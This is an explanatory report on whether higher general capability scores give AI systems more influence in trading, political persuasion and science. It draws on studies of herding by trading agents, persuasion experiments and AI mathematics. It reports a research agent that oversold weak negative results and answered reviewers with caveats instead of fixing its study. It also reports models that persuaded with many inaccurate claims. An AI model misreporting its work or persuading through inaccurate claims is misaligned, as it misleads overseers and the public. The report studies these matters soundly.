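An order's effect on price can be calculated without the general score. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, an order worth 0.01% of a normal day's trading moves the price by 0.02%. If a hundred accounts place that order at once and the rule holds for their combined order, the price moves by 0.2%. If half of them buy and half sell, the orders roughly cancel out.

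A higher general score could still increase a model's influence indirectly. A bank may be more willing to let a model place orders without approval if the model has done well on the exams and analyst tasks discussed earlier, and customers may move their savings to a service that advertises the top model. In both cases, the model gains influence because people entrust more to it on the basis of its score, even if the score doesn't help predict returns.

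An ordinary model could raise a household's expected returns through advice that requires no stock-picking skill. Suppose a family keeps $10,000 in a savings account at 3%, and an AI adviser persuades them to move it into an index fund with an expected return of 7%. They can expect to earn $400 more a year, in exchange for more risk. A very skilled stock picker who beat the index by one percentage point would add another $100 a year.

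An adviser can do harm in the same way. In Wang's simulation of 2020, with names hidden, the agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked on 19 February and 14% when it bottomed out on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to 42%. Households that followed such advice would have sold low and missed much of the rebound. If enough money had followed it, the selling would also have deepened the fall.

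### Many accounts, few models

The danger in that last example comes from many accounts selling together. If *N* accounts have returns with the same standard deviation *σ*, and every pair correlates at *ρ*, the standard deviation of their average return is

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*).

If a thousand accounts decide independently, individual mistakes nearly cancel out, and the average varies only 3% as much as a single account. If the accounts all use one model and their decisions correlate at 0.3, the average varies 55% as much. If they are split evenly among five models, and decisions are uncorrelated from one model to another, it varies 25% as much. The number of models and their similarity therefore matter far more than the number of firms using them.

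*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows directly how alike accounts run by the same model can be. In the study, 200 agents each traded US stocks at live prices with $100,000 in simulated money for seven days in October 2026. Fifty agents ran on each of four models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some could read messages or notes from other agents on the same model, while others worked in isolation.

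All fifty Opus agents bought shares in the chip maker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated Opus agents bought at the same price in the same second. Five of the ten isolated DeepSeek agents bought the stock, as did two of the ten isolated Grok agents. The agents had the same instructions and tools, and research assistants running on the same models, so the difference probably comes from the model that made the decisions. Averaging ten runs of one model can't remove a tendency that all the runs share.

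Communication made agents' portfolios more alike on two of the four models. Isolated DeepSeek agents had an average portfolio overlap of 14%, excluding SPY, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups that communicated. For Grok, the overlap rose from 8% to between 20% and 44% on message boards, but hardly rose when agents could only read each other's notes. Each arrangement had only one group of ten agents per model, so part of these differences may be chance.

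With these shared positions, the accounts together gained 0.62% while SPY gained 1.86%, and only 35 of the 200 accounts beat SPY. Losses on chip stocks offset most of the gains on energy stocks. The GPT-6.1 Sol accounts trailed SPY by the least, mainly because they kept 82% of their money in it. Seven days are too few to judge any model's skill, but these results extend the evidence to larger models than Wang tested and show no sign of an advantage.

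Fayaz and colleagues work for a company that develops trading technology, and their simulated orders could not move prices. Barton and colleagues' first platform used real money. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of its 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. The accounts shared a model, a prompt format and a view of the market, so the rush can't be attributed to any one of these. The company behind the platform also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", which it defined as at least ten accounts selling within ten minutes. That threshold is low for a platform with about a hundred trades every ten minutes. Most trading also took place in five-minute periods with both buyers and sellers, so the hour of mass buying is a clearer sign of herding than the cascades.

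This evidence comes from small experiments and a market in twelve novelty cryptocurrencies, not from the pension funds and banks whose joint selling would worry a central bank. Professional investors also set their own limits and add their own data, which should make accounts using the same model trade less alike. To estimate the risk, a supervisor would need to know how much capital follows each model's decisions, how often a person can overrule them, and how strongly the resulting trades correlate in a bad week. Leaderboards may increase the risk even when scores don't predict returns. If the top two models trade equally well but most firms buy the one with the higher score, more capital will be exposed to the same mistakes at the same time.

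## Does a higher general score bring more political influence?

Persuasion is much easier to measure than skill at investing. A researcher can randomly assign people to different models, ask for their opinions before and after a conversation, and see the effect within minutes. Experiments with tens of thousands of people have directly measured how much a conversation with a model changes people's opinions on politics. But political influence also depends on whether voters have such conversations, whether the effect lasts until election day, and whether it changes how they vote.

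### Are larger models more persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

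The models' training compute varied more than ten-thousandfold. Across all models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Better post-training might explain the larger models' advantage, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave a group of open models the same conversational training. In that group, each tenfold increase added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among models with their developers' own post-training, it added only 0.32 points, and the interval (−1.18 to 1.85) includes zero.

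A gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute adds up to between 7 and 8 points over the full range of models, from one with half a billion parameters to Grok-3. That is large compared with the frontier models' average effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 10.6 points. But a campaign would choose among frontier models, which differ much less in scale, so other differences matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points, compared with 8.62 for the August 2024 version, though both are thought to have used the same amount of training compute. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.50 points, a gain that would take about 160 times as much compute on the overall trend. The March version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), which are probably much larger.

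Ruan and colleagues found that some developers get more capability out of the same compute, so scale is only a proxy for the general capability factor. OpenAI's later post-training may also have raised GPT-4o's benchmark scores, in which case the newer version was both more capable and more persuasive. The GPT-4o comparison therefore shows that compute predicts persuasion poorly at the frontier, but it is weaker evidence about how well a capability index would predict it.

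Another experiment separates general capability from persuasiveness more cleanly. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve candidate replies and the reward model selected one. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. The procedure did not change Llama itself, so its benchmark scores would have stayed the same. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model's gain depended partly on a large one. The same procedure added only 0.63 points on average to models that had their developers' own post-training.

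Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence also added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 points.

These results are from models that were at the frontier in May 2025. Much more capable models have come out since, and the trend may not have continued in a straight line.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

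Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two US issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants who live in the state. They measured how many more people ended up supporting the position the model argued for than in a group that saw nothing political.

In the first study, in August 2025, the models raised support on the immigration issue by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points. A technical fault had removed the video for that issue, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of an earlier experiment for differences between the participants.

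The second study, in November, used newer models from three of the four developers and did not include an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was much the same in the August study, with Claude first, Gemini and GPT in the middle and Grok usually last.

Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that models are now more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had found Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as persuasive as the advertisements. But the instructions also changed. In the earlier experiments, the chatbots had to use simple language, listen actively and build rapport,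 and they typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In the newer experiments, they wrote 614 and then 757 words. Longer conversations could explain part of the improvement.

Grok 4 was tested in both of the newer studies, so we can measure the other developers' progress against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 was 1.0 point behind Grok, while GPT-5 was 3.8 ahead. Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9. All three developers also gained relative to Grok on immigration. We would expect these gains if more capable generations persuade better, but they are weak evidence. An unlucky sample for Grok in November would have produced the same pattern, and the November models always argued against the participant's existing view.

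The study provides little evidence on whether a general score ranks models released at about the same time by how persuasive they are. Chen and colleagues did not compare persuasion with a capability index. Even if they had, two unrelated rankings of four models would match perfectly once in 24 times. They do cite the investment firm Bridgewater, which assessed Gemini 3 as the largest jump in performance for more than half a year, but Gemini 3 was no more persuasive than GPT-5, which had come out in August.

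The models' order also depended on the instructions. When told only to persuade, GPT-5 came first with 20.4 points, ahead of Claude with 17.4. When told to use information, GPT-5 fell to last place with 11.0, and Claude rose to 20.3. The standard errors are three to five points, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-4.1 had a similar, statistically clearer drop in August. A single general score can't predict which of two models will persuade better if one sentence in the prompt can reverse their order.

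### When capable models decline to persuade

Experiments on people are expensive, so many researchers use automated tests instead. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports nine such tests on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures general capability as the average of two benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions. Eight of the nine tests gave reliable results. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

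| Task | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Change a listener's stance on a social or political claim | 0.90 |
| Justify a choice between two debate arguments | 0.65 |
| Talk someone into eating less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get someone to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
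| Con someone into giving money | −0.04 |
| Convince someone of a false claim | −0.57 |

None of the nine tests used human participants. In seven, GPT-4.1-mini played the person to be persuaded. In another, GPT-4o scored the persuasive text. In the last, the text was scored by a smaller model trained on people's judgements of which of two texts was more persuasive.

The task closest to politics has the highest correlation. This would strongly support the general factor if GPT-4.1-mini responded to arguments as voters do, but nobody has shown that it does. The fifteen models also differ widely in capability, which makes a high correlation more likely. The tests mostly ranked the smallest models as the least persuasive. But among the five frontier models, the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.00, so at least some of these tests must be poor measures of general persuasiveness.

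Capable models did badly on the bottom two tasks largely because they declined them. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every request to con someone out of money, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when asked to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the listener in 91% of cases, compared with 63% for the median model. The negative correlation on this task therefore reflects how often the models complied. Their ability to deceive seems to have increased with general capability.

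For someone who wants to spread a political lie, a less capable model that complies may be more useful than a more capable one that refuses. EXAONE 4.0.1 32B declined 12% of the false-claim tasks, directly or indirectly, while Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84%. Developers determine how often a model refuses during post-training, and they can change this without much effect on its benchmark scores. A regulator who takes a low score on a manipulation test as a sign of low ability could be badly wrong, because the model may be very persuasive once someone gets around its refusals.

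Refusals matter much less for ordinary political argument. In the November study by Chen and colleagues, only one conversation ended with a model declining to take a side. All the leading models will apparently argue honestly for a higher minimum wage if a campaign asks them to.

Dementaviciute and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people read single messages rather than having conversations. Larger models' advantage mostly disappeared after adjusting for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. If the same holds for conversations, general capability matters mainly up to the point where a model can argue coherently, and every current frontier model is well past that point.

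### Why AI beats expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with either a person or a frontier model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

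Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the issues and been paid to research them. The models moved opinions by about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This may have helped a little, since the debaters then moved opinions by 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

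The debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. When the AI had to write messages as short and as slowly as the coached debaters did, the gap between them closed (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

With the limit, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. In the 2025 experiments, too, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

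This helps explain how AI can be much more persuasive than people while one model is only slightly more persuasive than another. Any language model can write hundreds of words in seconds, whatever its score on a capability index. A more knowledgeable model may find more relevant things to say, but if listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, the greater accuracy that usually comes with capability will add little to its persuasiveness.

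The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Nobody assigned it at random, and limiting a message's length also limits how well it can develop an argument or respond to an objection. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how much each of 4,790 conversations relied on named sources and numbers, and found almost no relationship with persuasion. Urging people to take a specific action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship. That analysis is also correlational, and a model may well save such appeals for people it has already persuaded.

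### From a changed answer to a changed vote

Most of the effect in these experiments fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the 1.59 points gained from a tenfold increase in compute faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, about 0.2 points would remain.

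In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A campaign might avoid much of this loss by talking to people just before they vote. Repeated conversations might also sustain or increase the effect, but these studies did not test that.

Changing an opinion is also different from changing behaviour. In the fourth experiment with expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. So AI can affect what people do with real money, although only £1 was at stake. When the same people got another pound about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

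Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. If that is right, even a perfect ranking of models by how much they change opinions could mislead a campaign that needs volunteers or higher turnout.

Field evidence from elections is much thinner. An experiment by Lin and others covered three elections and twelve models, according to Chen and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can shift voters' preferences. A stated preference is closer to a vote than an opinion on college fees is, but it is still only what a participant tells a researcher. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but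 these reports don't measure the effect of those conversations.

Experience with older campaign methods suggests caution. Chen and colleagues cite a review co-written by Kalla of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in US general elections. Voters in the last weeks of a campaign have often made up their minds, and they hear from both sides.

Competition between campaigns also limits how much each gains from a better model. If both parties in a close race switch to next year's most persuasive model, each may win over more people without changing the result. As in trading, the advantage comes from having a better model than a rival. A party with sole access to a capable model could gain a good deal, and so could a developer that decides which positions its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developer would have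 this power even if every campaign had equal access.

### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

In the experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. A campaign would first have to find people willing to do so, and Chen and colleagues tried this in 2025. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations at about $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. In their survey experiment, 5 in 100 people had still changed their minds after five weeks. If the same is true of people who respond to an advertisement, each persuaded voter costs

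$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48. Chen and colleagues estimate that traditional video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their mind about an immigration policy, but not necessarily their vote.

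The comparison depends heavily on one assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of the effect outside the survey that it had inside, where people had instructions to pay attention. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. Showing an advertisement once costs $0.05, and it would also persuade 5 in 100 viewers if it worked as well as in the survey. If it keeps only a share *s* of that effect, the cost per persuaded voter is

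$0.05 / (0.05 × *s*) = $1/*s*.

At 1%, the lowest figure given by any of the twelve experts surveyed, the cost of advertisements is $100. At the median expert's figure of 14%, it is about $7. Above about 2%, advertisements are cheaper than all three chatbot estimates. People who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably more attentive than people waiting for a YouTube video to start, so the chatbot may deserve a smaller reduction. But the claim that chatbots are cheaper is much less certain than it appears from the figures.

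Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active US users would persuade about 5,500 of them. Chen and colleagues estimate that reaching 130 million adults through Meta would persuade 57,000. A month of YouTube advertisements shown to 42 million viewers would persuade 21,000 if 1% of the survey effect remained, and nearly 300,000 if 14% remained, as the median expert estimated.

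A better model would not change these figures much. A tenfold increase in compute would raise a frontier model's effect by about 15%, from 10.6 points to 12.2. If the lasting effect rose in proportion, the $74 cost would fall to about $64. A campaign would save more by getting 2 in 100 people to start a conversation, rather than 1 in 100, because advertising made up nearly all of the cost. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that the reach of digital content in general varies far more than its persuasiveness.

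The estimates are from early 2025, and newer models are more persuasive. The cost of getting someone's attention may also have changed as more people have become used to chatbots.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics?

A campaign doesn't have to pay for conversations that people start themselves. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that, in a mid-October survey of 5,273 people, 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. Of those users, 76% asked where candidates stood on the issues, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions on how to vote.

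Other surveys give higher figures because their questions are broader. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai) reports that 15% of registered voters surveyed by Change Research in May planned to get political information from chatbots, while 68% were likely to rely on news articles. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally. But 63% were uncomfortable using one to help choose a candidate. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults got news from chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information. People may therefore encounter political answers from AI without thinking of it as election research, for example in the summaries above their search results.

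Suppose the 3% of adults who wanted voting advice all had conversations as persuasive as those in the expert study, all in the same direction. The immediate effect of 12.9 points would move the average opinion among all adults by only about 0.4 points, and the 1.9 points that remained after several months would move it by about 0.06. A shift of 0.4 points could still matter in a very close race, but tripling the number of users would increase the effect far more than any plausible upgrade of the model.

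In most of these conversations, unlike in the experiments, nobody has also told the chatbot to persuade. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it should not say how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by his criteria. The information it included could still affect his choice. On immigration, for example, it had a detailed record for the sitting senator but less on her challenger. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's view of the world, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that supports what users already lean towards, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

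Chatbots can also influence an election by getting simple facts wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbots by a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for instance, missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on these questions about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because some tests used its programming interface instead of its website. The nonprofit says it compared the two and got similar results.

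Claude models changed opinions the most in both sets of experiments with recent models, but Claude models also did badly at telling people when to register. The versions tested may have differed, and accuracy on such questions probably depends on whether a chatbot looks up the current rules. Better models and better search should make these errors rarer, which would reduce this kind of influence on turnout because chatbots would send fewer people to the polls on the wrong day.

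## Does a higher general score bring more influence in science?

An AI system can succeed in science in four ways. It can score well on science benchmarks, complete a research task such as running an experiment and writing it up, contribute to a discovery that other researchers confirm, or change what scientists study and publish. The first two are domain tests, and the last two are domain outcomes. A discovery can be confirmed without changing research, as when a theorem is new and correct but makes no difference to anyone's work.

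### AlphaFold has no general score

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use these shapes to study how proteins work and how drugs might bind to them, and finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which won an international prediction contest in 2020, learned mainly from structures biologists had already determined. It can't read a question or write a sentence, so it can't take the tests that make up a capability index.

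When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave two of AlphaFold's developers half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, it reported that more than two million people in 190 countries had used the system. Papers have cited the 2021 *Nature* article on AlphaFold 2 tens of thousands of times. Many biologists never need to run the system themselves, because a free database holds its predictions for about 200 million proteins.

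These counts measure reach. Google DeepMind also cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 increased their submissions of new experimental structures by over 40%. This increase is closer to a measure of influence, but the most productive laboratories may have been the quickest to adopt the tool.

AlphaFold shows that an AI system can have a large influence on science without a high general score. A higher score may still help, because AlphaFold is not evidence of how language models compare with one another. People cite AlphaFold because it succeeded, and a fair comparison would also include the specialised systems that nobody uses.

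Protein structure was also unusually well suited to a specialised system, because biologists had a precise question, more than 100,000 solved examples and a clear way to score predictions. Where scientists have none of these, they can't easily train such a system, and general capability may matter more.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence that more capable models make more discoveries, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 unsolved ones. He picked only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

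To solve a problem, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour time limit, and no internet access or human help. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted controlled conditions because AI companies had been announcing their successes without saying how many problems they had tried or how much they had spent.

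A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of the two concerns infinite networks in which every finite part can be made two-colourable by deleting a few links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some of these networks need infinitely many colours. The model proved that three colours always suffice if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough.

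The difference between GPT-6 Astra and the other four models is almost certainly real, at least on these two problems. Two successes against none could easily be luck if every attempt had the same small chance, but Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts. Counting all of them, it solved one problem six times out of six and the other four out of four, never spending more than $271. The other four models failed on both.

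It is less clear whether general capability explains the difference. GPT-6 Astra was the newest of the five models, and OpenAI may have trained it more heavily on mathematics. The other four all scored zero, so their results can't show whether a few index points matter among them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) predicts that progress on the set will be at least somewhat correlated with progress in general mathematical ability, but calls this inference "not airtight".

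Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some of a model's ability. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the Lean library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model may therefore find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before formalising it.

Larger budgets helped only a little. Epoch AI's benchmark run with GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, while all its attempts with the model cost over $220,000 and solved five. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. By 29 October, however, humans or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

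### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results in algebra, geometry, number theory, computer science and other fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of them.

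According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly put this at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result was about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems. These figures don't show whether the newer model makes discoveries more cheaply, because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty and OpenAI did not require a Lean proof of every result.

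The manuscripts would be strong evidence for the general factor if we knew the model's general score. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's name at the time. Outsiders therefore could not place it on a capability index, and they also could not tell how much specialised mathematical training it had received.

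The results do suggest that the model's ability carries over from one part of mathematics to another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer describes finding a technique he had used in a few unexpected contexts in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could hardly be further apart. The "deep" explanation of the general factor predicts this kind of transfer. But transfer within mathematics provides little evidence about chemistry or medicine.

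### Are the proofs correct?

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate is probably higher, because few people had read the manuscripts closely by then.

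Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the proofs without Lean verification and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

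A Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means, and four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had done this for the 372 results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow always behave well. The study, led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but readers of the paper would be studying a different argument.

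AI may also reduce the work of checking results. Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in September 2026, and by November its researchers said they could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. If this work keeps going well, the share of AI results that people can trust will depend less on how much time human referees have.

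### Do mathematicians use the results?

The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had helped him avoid technical difficulties in his own work. But 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the proof had not yet been verified, and Kim doubted whether anyone understood it.

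Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, found that one of OpenAI's proofs also solved a harder problem about the limits of computer circuits. fraza.ua's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports this, citing New Scientist, and notes that it took people to recognise the result's importance. A manuscript can therefore gain influence after publication, depending on who reads it.

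Most of the proofs were hard to read. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would establish that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, apparently no human had understood it or almost any of the others. Until someone understands it, mathematicians can cite the theorem but can't easily use the proof's methods.

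A confirmed result may also matter little to the scientists who seem closest to it. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied with it. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but said it was unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments so well.

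The release had a faster effect on what mathematicians choose to do. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own result on Unique Games because of a rumoured AI proof. Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin saw many of the problems he was working on solved at once, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the Guardian. He sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time explaining their knowledge to other scientists and the public.

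Terence Tao, whom Willison (2026) quotes, fears that mathematicians would have a reason to keep their ideas secret if the mere rumour of a promising project led others to attack the problem with AI. Nobody has measured how many are doing so. These accounts show that very capable models can disrupt a field even when few people understand their output, but we can't tell from them whether mathematics as a whole will advance faster.

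Solving problems is also only part of mathematical research. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its problems itself, because those problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If they are right, the model can do more of a researcher's job than a benchmark of fixed problems measures.

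### Research that a computer can't check

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on research questions without a known answer or an automatic checker. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

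The agent completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agent proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but it tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

The agent failed despite having enough resources. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, and in both the agent abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours. The agent also had to send its drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems that the authors later raised, but it usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

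Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The results were similar, so the failures probably aren't specific to one model or one piece of software. But two models and two papers are too few to estimate a correlation between general scores and research quality. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers too poor for this bias to change the verdict, and they have published materials from the experiments so others can judge.

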